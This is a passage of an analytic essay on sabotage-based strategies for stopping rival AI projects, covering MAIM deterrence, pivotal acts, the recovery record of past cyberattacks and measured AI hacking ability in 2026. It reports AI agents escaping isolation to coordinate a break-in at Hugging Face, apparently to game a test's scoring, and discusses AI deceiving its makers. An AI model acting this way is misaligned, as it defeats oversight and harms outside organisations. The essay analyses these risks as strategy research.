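Hendrycks and Khoja also say that their critics are really complaining about the race to superintelligence, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states into attacking each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That seems right, and it means critics need a better way to handle those fears, but it doesn't make a state any more likely to notice a secret project.

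### Dispersed data centres and quick recovery

Even a state that finds the right project may not be able to hold it back for long. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and return to an earlier saved copy, much as victims of ordinary cyberattacks restore their files. An attack meant to destroy chips would have to work on the same variety of hardware that Critch's engineer described, and MIRI adds that the owners could turn off the power once they saw what was happening. Missiles and drones would also have trouble reaching enough targets. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit all the necessary sites without nuclear weapons.

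That would be a serious objection to a permanent shutdown, but MAIM doesn't require one. Disabling the few data centres large enough for a particular training run might delay that run even if hundreds of smaller centres survived. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do this now, because the largest centres are hard to hide and most laboratories have lax security. They add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

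Harris and Harris, who spent a year investigating how the United States might protect a national superintelligence project, describe many of the same weaknesses. American data centres rely on components made in China and on Taiwan's chip factories, and important infrastructure can take years to replace. A developer might therefore recover from damaged software in days but wait years for new hardware. This gives an attacker who wants a lasting effect a strong reason to choose physical damage, which is also the kind of attack most likely to start a war.

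*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, by Delaney, reviews the arguments on both sides. He notes that developers could move into fortified underground data centres or spread a training run over many sites. This would be slow and expensive, so the threat of sabotage might delay them even if no attack succeeded. He also lists a drastic way to counter dispersal, which is to explode a few nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere. Their electromagnetic pulses might destroy enough electronics across the United States to set AI back by years. They would also destroy electronics unrelated to AI and give the United States, a nuclear power, strong reason to retaliate.

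Mazarr would rather have states make sabotage harder. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse, harden and duplicate its AI infrastructure. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many small steps, so he doesn't think either country will suddenly be able to dominate the other. In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience and do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

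If they got what they wanted, an attacker would have more targets and a lower chance of hitting each one. That would be reassuring if the main danger were a war between governments that feared each other's AI. But if Yudkowsky is right about misaligned AI, the same change would protect dangerous projects from anyone who might need to stop them.

Supporters of MAIM want governments to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting the projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney suggests remote data centres, which an attacker could destroy with less loss of life, and cybersecurity below the highest level, so that rivals can see in and use cyberattacks instead of bombs. Weaker cybersecurity seems at odds with a company's need to keep criminals from stealing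 its weights. Still, these suggestions show that the difficulty of sabotage depends partly on what governments decide to build.

### Whether the threat would change anyone's mind

A government that expects sabotage to set its project back a year may still go ahead, since stopping voluntarily would mean giving up the whole project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made this objection, and MIRI makes a similar one. When a government believes that the prize is permanent security and the alternative is subjugation, a delay is a weak punishment. The attacker may then have to threaten cities, power stations or other things the government values more, which makes war more likely.

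Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A government that insists on racing would have to spend money and effort on defence, which would slow its research. Threats aimed at especially risky methods might push it toward safer ones. If it refused all inspections and ignored every warning, other states would at least have good evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a government would keep racing once it expected such a strong response.

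This reply is persuasive about delay, but a government that races more slowly and safely may still build superintelligence. The reply gives no assurance that this superintelligence will be under control.

Other critics object to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Wildeford argues against the whole proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Delaney also doubt that states could reliably identify who had attacked them and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need retaliation. States would attack a project because it threatened them, and a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to be careful even if it never learns who was responsible.

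*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a LessWrong post, claims that MAIM fails because it doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Taken literally, that can't be the problem, because any game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random. It matters more whether the equilibrium would be peaceful, which depends on what each government believes about its chances of winning the race, surviving an attack and keeping its project secret.

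MIRI itself suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the large data centres that developers need for training. Outsiders can observe both more easily than research. Scher and colleagues later built their draft agreement around this sort of monitoring. An earlier line would give states more time to respond, but they would have to forgo some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

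Delaney has estimated how likely China is to force the United States to slow down. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and the three steps may not be as independent as he assumes. He also counts a delay of just six months as a success, a small fraction of the time that Yudkowsky thinks alignment could take.

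## What past cyberattacks destroyed and what survived in backups

Many plans for stopping rivals depend at least partly on hacking, either for one decisive strike or for the repeated sabotage threatened under MAIM. Years of destructive cyberattacks by governments and criminals provide some evidence of how much these attacks destroy and how quickly the victims recover.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The engineer who commented under Critch's first post put the damage at about 10% of Iran's centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), published by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, gives a similar figure based on reports by UN nuclear inspectors. It found that Iran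 had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, apparently because they had broken. That was between 11% and 12% of the 8,692 centrifuges the plant had at its peak.

Glaser (2017), in *Cyberwar on Iran Won’t Work. Here’s Why*, gives nearly the same number of damaged centrifuges but says they were a fifth of the plant's total. He may be counting only the centrifuges that were enriching uranium, since Iran had installed thousands more that it wasn't using.

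Iran's centrifuges also broke often without sabotage. Officials close to the UN inspectors told Albright and colleagues that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, and the plant's design allowed operators to replace them quickly. If Stuxnet caused the extra breakages, it added roughly a year's worth within a few months. The damage was mostly in one section of the plant. The section next to it showed no obvious, widespread damage, possibly because Iran had bought equipment from several suppliers and Stuxnet attacked only certain types. That would support the engineer's point that variety protects defenders, but the operators may instead have replaced broken machines in that section before the inspectors' next report.

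Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from no time to more than five years. The security company Kaspersky Lab gave the highest estimate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Langner's *Stuxnet’s Secret Twin* (2013) concluded that cyberweapons work. In February 2011, Albright and colleagues thought the attack had delayed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacement centrifuges, but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). The political scientist Jon Lindsay found "at best" a temporary slowdown in the rate of enrichment.

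Barzashka (2013) was the most sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, she called the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and argued that the worm may even have helped Iran. Her main evidence was that the plant's performance improved every year, including during the attack. Glaser reports that monthly production of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms over that period, and that the stockpile grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013.

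These figures rule out a collapse, but they can't show how fast the plant would have grown without Stuxnet, and Barzashka concedes that it might have grown faster. Albright and colleagues found that the plant was producing far less than its designers had intended. For several months in 2010 it also needed more raw material for each kilogram of enriched uranium, though they could not say whether Stuxnet was responsible. The five-year estimate has the least support, because Iran kept adding to its stockpile throughout. A delay of some months in the plant's expansion seems more likely.

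Stuxnet is also evidence against relying on air gaps. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, but the worm still reached them, presumably on a removable drive. Albright and colleagues thought it could have taken months to get there. However, the Iranians had not defended the plant carefully. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange with Kello over how dangerous cyberattacks are, Lindsay pointed out that the plant relied on default passwords and that its staff had not fixed publicly known flaws. An AI laboratory that expected an attack could easily do better. A patient attacker might still get past some air gaps, but would have much more trouble getting past several in the same week.

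Lindsay also argued that the attackers held back because they feared the Iranians would notice. They designed the worm to make enrichment less efficient, not to cause a catastrophic breakdown. Albright and colleagues likewise say that Stuxnet failed if its purpose was to destroy every centrifuge, but may have succeeded for a while if its purpose was to break some of them in secret. So such an attack could have destroyed more than 10% of the centrifuges. But a team carrying out a pivotal act could not protect itself by doing so little damage that nobody noticed.

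Even this limited success was expensive. Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, on top of what the intelligence agencies had already spent on expertise and equipment. In his 2013 article on Stuxnet, he concluded that the complexity of such weapons makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally realise.

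After security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, Iran received free advice and software repairs from experts around the world. Barzashka thought Iran also became more careful, making another cyberattack harder. According to The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021), an explosion and fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant for assembling centrifuges at Natanz, and another explosion and a blackout followed there in April 2021. In June 2025, fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered, its presumed makers, Israel and the United States, were attacking Iran, with Natanz among the targets (Aanonsen, *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, 2025).

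### Shamoon at Saudi Aramco

In August 2012, a program called Shamoon wiped the office computers of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Analysts generally blame Iran. CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) describes 35,000 computers partly wiped or totally destroyed within hours, though Aramco put the number at about 30,000. Employees went back to typewriters and fax machines, and the company turned away tanker trucks because it had no way to take payment.

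Aramco kept producing oil because production ran on isolated systems that Shamoon did not reach. MajorGeeks' *Aramco Hack Aimed at Curbing Oil Production* (2012), summarising a *New York Times* report, says an Aramco vice-president believed the attackers wanted to stop the flow of oil and gas. If so, they failed, despite doing enormous damage to the company's office computers. An attacker could similarly wipe every laptop at an AI company and cause little delay if its training computers were on a separate network.

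Accounts differ on how long Aramco took to recover. The company said it had restored its main internal network services after ten days, The Register (2012) reported. But Chris Kubecka, a security specialist who worked for Aramco after the attack, said it needed five months to come back online, according to Dark Reading's *Inside The Aftermath Of The Saudi Aramco Breach*. The company may have restored the most important services first, and it had good reason to sound reassuring. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, a case summary by a NATO-affiliated research centre, says that the attackers published passwords on 29 August, including the chief executive's, to prove they could still get in.

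Aramco flew employees on its private planes to factories in Southeast Asia, where they bought 50,000 hard drives, enough to raise the price for other buyers. Kubecka said the staff could have reused the wiped drives, but that sorting through them would have taken too long. So the attack erased a great deal of information but left much of the equipment usable, as the engineer would have expected.

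In 2014, hackers disabled Sony Pictures' network in an hour, months after first breaking in. According to Fortune (2015), the studio had to pay its 7,000 employees with paper cheques. The hackers had copied the company's data before destroying it, and five of its films ended up on piracy websites, so a destructive attack can leave extra copies of the data it destroys.

### NotPetya at Maersk

NotPetya, released in June 2017, is the closest precedent for a destructive attack on many large companies at once. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The main target was Ukraine, but the program spread far beyond it and hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, among others. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that its staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

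Maersk was able to restore its network after NotPetya partly because of a power cut in Ghana, as Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. The company had recent backups of most of its servers, but not of its domain controllers, the machines that record who may use the network and what they may do. It had about 150 domain controllers, each meant to serve as a backup for the others. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which the power cut had already taken offline. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data to England, so an employee flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who took it the rest of the way.

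The 150 copies would have protected Maersk against a fire or a broken machine, but they were almost no protection against a program that could reach every copy on the network. Critics of pivotal acts can fairly point to the server in Ghana as the sort of survivor that an attacker would not think of. Still, Maersk came very close to losing every copy of vital data, and it was saved by luck. Someone trying to end a rival's AI project would look for the last copy, which these attackers did not do because they had no particular interest in Maersk.

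Other large companies, including the drug maker Merck and the delivery company TNT, also suffered heavy losses from NotPetya and stayed in business.

### When attackers reach the backups

Some victims have lost their backups too. On 18 August 2023, attackers encrypted the servers of CloudNordic, a Danish company that hosted websites and email, along with its primary and secondary backups. The company said it could not and would not pay the ransom. Most of its customers lost everything they had stored there, and could recover only what they had saved elsewhere. CloudNordic believed the attack had spread while it was moving servers between data centres, when it connected machines from separate networks to the internal network it used to manage all its servers.

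Code Spaces, which stored source code for other companies, closed after a similar loss in 2014. An intruder got into the account that controlled its rented Amazon servers and deleted most of its data and backups. These included backups the company considered off-site, which were vulnerable because the same account could delete them.

Such losses seem to be fairly common. In 2024, the security company Sophos surveyed nearly 3,000 organisations that ransomware had hit within the past year. The attackers had tried to compromise the backups in 94% of cases, and 57% of those attempts succeeded. Sophos has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells protection against ransomware, and some of the victims may have had another copy that survived. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a company can recover just because it makes backups.

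These rates are also far too low for a pivotal act to rely on. If there were ten rivals and an attacker had an independent 57% chance of reaching each one's backups, it would reach all of them only about 0.4% of the time. An intelligence agency would presumably do better than the average criminal gang, but some rivals would also be more careful than the average victim.

### What an AI developer would need to recover

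To recover from an attack like these, an AI developer would need its model weights, code and training data, along with working chips and people who knew how to use them. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 to allow rough estimates of how hard some of these would be to preserve or replace.

The weights of DeepSeek's V3 are 671 billion numbers, called parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 1.3 terabytes, and DeepSeek released a more compact version about half that size. An ordinary 20-terabyte hard drive, which fits in a desk drawer, could store a model roughly fifteen times as large as V3. Copying V3 onto the drive would take an hour or two. Most companies with leading closed models do not publish the models' sizes, but storing one would take a few such drives at most.

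A developer would need more than the weights to resume an unfinished training run, because the training program also updates and stores several other numbers for each parameter. These might bring the total for a model like V3 to about 10 terabytes, which would still fit on the same drive.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. At about four bytes per token, this is roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on three 20-terabyte drives. A developer that lost its data could collect much of it from the internet again, but would have to repeat the cleaning and selection. The code takes up much less space, and engineers often have copies on their own computers.

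If an attacker destroyed every copy of the weights, the developer could train the model again. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 GPUs for about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days. The second attempt would probably go more smoothly, because the staff would already know which methods worked. Erasing the weights of a model like V3 would therefore delay the developer by about two months, unless it had also lost its code and data. Larger models can take longer to train, but their developers also have more chips.

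Chips are the one kind of equipment on the list that a developer can't back up. If they survived, as the machines did in most of these attacks, the developer would still have to reinstall the software. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, at eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. That is about three times as many as Maersk reinstalled, but they would be much more alike than the computers of a shipping company with offices all over the world. A few weeks seems a reasonable guess for how long a well-prepared developer would take to reinstall everything. Keeping the intruders from coming back might take longer, as Aramco found.

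Offline copies are cheap, but not every developer may keep one. A company worried about theft wants as few copies of its weights as possible, and a drive in a desk drawer is easy to steal. Those precautions against theft could make it easier for an attacker to erase the model. Still, an attacker who could not rule out a hidden copy would not know whether the attack had worked.

Quiet tampering might do more lasting harm than erasing everything. According to Aanonsen, Stuxnet showed the operators at Natanz normal readings while the centrifuges were breaking, and management blamed human error. If somebody subtly damaged an AI model over several months of training, regular backups would contain the damage too. Once the developer noticed, it would have to find a copy from before the tampering began and repeat all the work since then. This could set it back months if the tampering went unnoticed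 for that long.

### How far the comparison holds

Most of these attackers did not want to destroy everything they could reach. Ransomware gangs want victims who can still pay, the makers of Stuxnet wanted to stay hidden, and NotPetya hit Maersk more or less by accident. In his reply to Lindsay, Kello argued that the lack of more severe cyberattacks does not prove they are impossible, because attackers may fear retaliation. He compared that inference to asking where all the nuclear attacks are. Jason Healey, another cyber conflict scholar, whom Aanonsen quotes, similarly thinks states have so far been unwilling to take bigger risks. People who believed they were saving humanity might take much greater ones.

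Greater willingness would not remove the technical difficulties, though. Aanonsen describes Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control, in which improving one tends to worsen the others. Stuxnet's makers kept fairly tight control over the damage, but needed years of preparation and did only limited harm. NotPetya was fast and very destructive, but it spread to companies that its makers probably had no reason to attack. A pivotal act by hacking would have to be fast enough that rivals could not disconnect, destructive enough that they could not recover, and controlled enough to spare hospitals and power stations.

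Healey replies that cyberattacks can hit many systems at once and that the effects of repeated attacks can add up. His second point supports MAIM more than it supports a single decisive strike.

The public record is also incomplete. Aanonsen describes the sources on Stuxnet as opaque and "selectively available", and much of what people know about it comes from journalists' interviews with unnamed officials. Victims have reasons to play down the damage, while security companies may profit from exaggerating it. If an attack was so subtle that the victim blamed its losses on bad luck, nobody would have recorded it as an attack. Small companies that lose everything and close may get less attention than large ones that recover, so the best-known cases probably make recovery look more common than it is.

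## Whether more capable AI would overcome the objection

Humans planned the attacks on Natanz, Aramco and Maersk, and most proponents of pivotal acts would probably agree that human hackers could not stop every rival. But these proponents have in mind an AI far more capable than any human attacker, and they expect it to have options that Stuxnet's makers did not.

Yudkowsky begins the list in *AGI Ruin* with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concludes that neither human ability nor human learning speed limits AI. His second point is that a sufficiently intelligent system with some way of influencing the outside world would easily "bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In his example of the emailed DNA sequences, the AI needs people only until the first tiny factory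 exists.

Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and says he heard less of this after DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold 2 predicted it well. But AlphaZero and AlphaFold both learned under unusually good conditions. A computer can simulate Go perfectly, so AlphaZero could play millions of practice games. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. An AI designing a new kind of machine may have neither a perfect simulator nor decades of measurements.

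### Why building takes time

The engineer who listed the obstacles to reaching every rival argues in the same comment that a superhuman AI could not get around them just by being cleverer than its critics. The engineer accepts that such an AI would solve problems faster and better than people do, but denies that it could skip the work that comes after finding a solution. On the hardware and software projects the engineer had worked on, finding the solution was probably less than 1% of the effort. If that is typical, an AI that did this part instantly would shorten a ten-year project by about five weeks at most.

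The engineer's main example is a swarm of tiny machines that melt GPUs or the factories that make them. The AI would have to work out how the machines sense their surroundings, move, get power and receive orders. The team would then have to manufacture the machines, and it couldn't use an existing chip factory without revealing the design. It would need its own building, with permits, clean rooms and custom machinery, and many contractors and technicians.

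According to the engineer, ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in large quantities, and some took more than 52 weeks during the chip shortage at the time. New chips took about 14 to 24 weeks to make, even in a factory that already had the right machines. The first version of anything this new would almost certainly fail, and the team would then have to find out why, change the design, perhaps order more parts, and try again.

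The engineer argues that the AI couldn't avoid this by taking over an automated factory, because no factory runs entirely without people and each one makes particular products. Somebody has to bring in the raw materials, move unfinished parts between production lines and physically adjust the machines to make anything else. A perfect simulation wouldn't remove the need for testing either, because a technician could still connect a wire to the wrong pin. Nobody has a complete theory of physics to base such a simulation on, and an AI that thought of several possible theories would need experiments to choose between them.

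All this would cost billions of dollars. The engineer thinks an AI could probably earn the money on the stock market, but not quickly. According to the comment, Medallion, a famously successful investment fund, averaged returns of 70% a year from 1994 to 2014. At that rate, $10 million takes almost nine years to become $1 billion. Money is a much smaller obstacle for today's leading AI companies, which already spend billions on hardware. But a company that suddenly built a large, strange factory would attract attention. Its technicians might talk about it, and its competitors would try to hire them.

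These delays matter because Yudkowsky expects the leaders to have little time, as little as three months even in his best case. One order of ordinary components could take that long.

The engineer's 1% probably understates what intelligence can do, though, because much of the other 99% is also thinking, such as working out why a prototype failed and what to change. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of testing and each takes 13 weeks, mostly spent waiting for parts, for a total of two and a half years. If an AI's better designs cut the ten rounds to three, the project takes nine months. The team could save more time by ordering spare parts early and testing several versions at once. Still, it would have to wait for at least one set of parts, and it couldn't know in advance that one round would be enough.

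The argument about building time also affects the case for stopping every rival. When another reader asked, the engineer agreed that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but said a misaligned one would first have to go through the same slow construction. If so, a rival's AI could not kill everyone on the day its makers finished it, and the rest of the world might have months or years to notice and respond. But machines that destroy GPUs and spare everything else must be much more selective than machines that only have to do harm, so the delay could be longer for the team trying to save the world than for the AI it fears.

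### Machines that copy themselves

Another commenter told the engineer to compare an AI's inventions to life rather than to human technology. Living things assemble themselves from simple, common ingredients, and the commenter saw no reason why an AI couldn't design machines that do the same and then join together into larger ones.

If more capable AI could design a machine that copies itself, most of the lead times would disappear, because the team would need to build only one that worked. Suppose the machine weighed as much as a bacterium, roughly a trillionth of a gram, and its numbers doubled every hour. With unlimited materials and energy, there would be more than a thousand tonnes of machines in about three days.

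The engineer called this elegant and agreed that the rest would follow from the first machine, but said that somebody would still have to build it. A device that assembles things atom by atom might do it, but nobody has one, so the team would have to build that first. Existing cells might make the parts, but the methods for giving cells new instructions are slow. The engineer believed that Pfizer had aimed to cut the time to make a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to 8. That vaccine carries the instructions for a single protein, and the company already had a working production line. The engineer also considered a series of ordinary chemical steps, but each would probably need its own new equipment, so the team would again be building one production line after another.

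Life shows that self-copying machines are possible, but not that people could make a new kind within months or that it could recognise a GPU. The engineer has no proof that the first machine would take years, only the observation that progress at this scale has so far needed increasingly elaborate equipment. An AI might find a much faster route using services that laboratories already sell, as Yudkowsky supposes. The team would still have to test the machines, and a fault is much worse in a machine that copies itself. The engineer thought it was a bad idea for anyone worried about destroying the world to build such machines on an AI's instructions.

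### AI attacks on computer networks in 2026

An attack through computer networks needs no new factory, so the argument about building time hardly applies to it. AI has also improved most visibly at such attacks since the engineer wrote. In 2022, no AI could break into a company's network by itself.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses a simulated attack on a small company's network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The simulated company was easier to attack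 than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

Mythos also failed a test that simulated an attack on industrial equipment, the kind of system Stuxnet used to cause physical damage. tokenfeed's *an ai just passed every cyberattack test britain could design*, an article on an obscure website, reports that a later version of Mythos passed the industrial test too, and finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This makes it harder to argue that AI can attack only data, but skill with industrial machinery doesn't solve the problem of destroying GPUs, which have no moving parts.

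In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

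Coordination was one of the difficulties on the engineer's list, and the July incident is good evidence that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves. But the agents in that incident attacked one company, which disclosed the break-in within days. A pivotal act would need agents to enter every rival's systems and wait there unnoticed until all the agents were ready.

On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. It had first treated a new model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. OpenAI rated its own product, but it also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities, according to Axios, which suggests that the rating was more than advertising.

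AISI's newest result, from December, is stronger evidence. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company that does secret commercial research, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. Unlike the network in "The Last Ones", this one had strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. The models had to gain control of the research part of the network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

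| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a success | $429 | $168 |

The success counts in the table come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At $168 each, attacks on 100 such networks would cost about $17,000, and copies of the model could carry them out at the same time. Finding the hundreds of exploits on the engineer's list may soon take little money or labour.

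The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the setup let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without any passwords. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or trying to stop them. The network was small and had no real users. But Help Net Security notes that a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the results, and AISI thinks the results probably understate what the models can do.

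Twelve successes in twelve runs are also not enough to show that an attack would reach every rival. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. At that rate, an attacker would have about an 8% chance of reaching all of ten rivals, if each attempt were independent. All twelve runs were against the same network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do against twelve different ones.

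The variation in run times is another problem. The Jakarta Post says that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run, and the median was three times as long. If an attack on 100 networks had a similar spread, the first copies to get in would have to hide for many hours before the others got in. Nobody has reported a test of whether they could stay hidden from a good security team. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models that start outside it as well as inside.

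### AI-assisted attacks on governments

Attackers used AI against several governments in the autumn of 2026. The European Commission detected one attack on 22 October and shut down several applications, most of which it had restored by 19 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Canada discovered on 25 November that someone had broken into its export permit system, and had it working again three days later. In Britain, officials suspended online pension and benefit services as a precaution, though payments continued. Some of the services were unavailable for more than 48 hours, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

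These attackers don't seem to have had abilities that ordinary hackers lack. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said recent AI-assisted attacks had exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply. The officials involved described interrupted services and possible data theft, not destroyed equipment. Nobody has identified the attackers in the Canadian or British cases or explained what they wanted, so the limited damage doesn't prove they couldn't have done more.

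The defenders disconnected their systems, much as the engineer had predicted. However, other organisations could still be attacked after the earlier attacks. The Commission confirmed its attack on 19 November, and on 21 November the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warned organisations with internet-facing systems. The disruption in Britain began only days later. A warning helps only those who act on it in time, and a government department can't stay offline for long when millions of people depend on its website. An AI developer that wanted to keep training a model could stay disconnected for months.

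### Defenders with the same models

A model that can find weaknesses in a system for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner, who can then fix them. According to the security company Airbus Protect (2026), when Anthropic announced Mythos, it restricted the model to a group of defensive partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI expects such models to greatly improve defence, though it gives no measurements of how much they have helped so far.

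The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result is close to the engineer's list of obstacles. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, watch constantly for intruders, prepare to isolate affected systems, keep tested backups, and take offline any old systems they could not properly monitor. Peter Haigh, the NCSC official who gave this advice, said none of it was new. Many organisations don't follow it. Haigh thought the newest models could perhaps already break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

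The rivals in a pivotal act would be harder targets than most companies, because they would be AI developers with powerful models. The leader's model would probably be better, but perhaps not for long. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months. Anyone could then use them for attack or defence. A pivotal act also fails if even one rival defends itself successfully, whereas security experts often say that a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

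Yudkowsky denies that any AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out a pivotal act, so it would not surprise him that today's models fall short. Astra's shortcomings are also weak evidence about an AI as far beyond Astra as Astra is beyond the models of 2022. Mythos succeeded three times against a weakly defended network, and eight months later Astra succeeded in every attempt against a much better defended one. Nobody can rule out that a far more capable system could persuade an employee to carry something across an air gap, or discover a way of damaging chips that no engineer knows about, though nobody has shown that it could.

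### Trusting an AI strong enough to succeed

If an AI could do all these things and stayed under its makers' control, the objection about backups and spare GPUs would be much weaker, since the team could keep striking. But an AI that can defeat every rival's defences can probably defeat its makers' too, so they would have to be right about its goals before they used it.

Yudkowsky compares such a system to the core of a nuclear reactor, which is safe only while its operators actively keep it from melting down. He also warns that a system may learn to behave well to deceive its makers, and may not start until it is intelligent enough for the deception to work. If so, years of good behaviour by weaker models would be little reassurance.

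The critic who expected people to fight over control of an obedient AI thought that having one would probably end in everyone's death. The critic added that if the AI won't take orders, its makers won't get to decide whether to carry out a pivotal act. A defender of pivotal acts replied that "probably" was too vague to settle anything, since every plausible future was probably fatal and some were far worse than others. The defender guessed that most of the good outcomes involve a dangerous AI that its makers align well enough to use for one limited task. This position is consistent, but it makes the pivotal act depend on solving much of the alignment problem.

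OpenAI's agents are a small example of AI becoming capable before it can be trusted. They coordinated an attack on a company and broke into it, though nobody had told them to. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A team that takes a week to notice what its agents have done could not supervise them while they disable the world's AI projects.

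The engineer preferred machines whose plans and programs people could understand before building anything. This would reduce the need for trust but slow the team down. It might also exclude the ideas that make a superhuman AI useful, since a plan that people can fully check is closer to one they could have thought of themselves.

Another commenter argued that the team should weigh the chance that its own AI is misaligned against the chance that somebody else builds a misaligned one while the team waits. Suppose the team's AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned today, and six more months of work would reduce this to 20%. Suppose also that a misaligned AI is always fatal and an aligned one always succeeds. Acting now gives humanity a 70% chance of survival. Waiting gives a better chance only if the chance that somebody else builds a misaligned AI in those six months is below 12.5%.

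The commenter asked whether there was any reason to think teams would get this comparison systematically wrong. One reason is that nobody can measure these numbers, and each team will have spent years hoping that its own AI is safe. Another is that any one team can act without the others' agreement. If several teams have equally risky AIs and each makes its own estimate, the first to act will probably be the one that most underestimates the risk.
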